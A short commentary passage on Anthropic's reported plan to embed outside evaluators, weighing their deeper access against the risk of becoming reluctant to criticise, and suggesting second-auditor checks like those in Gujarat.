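Anthropic has promised more than a yearly visit, and thezvi reports that it still plans to embed outside evaluators in the company. They should learn far more than someone who reads documents for a few weeks. But spending every day with the people whose work they review could make them reluctant to criticize it. Regular checks by a second auditor, like those in Gujarat, would help show whether this was happening.
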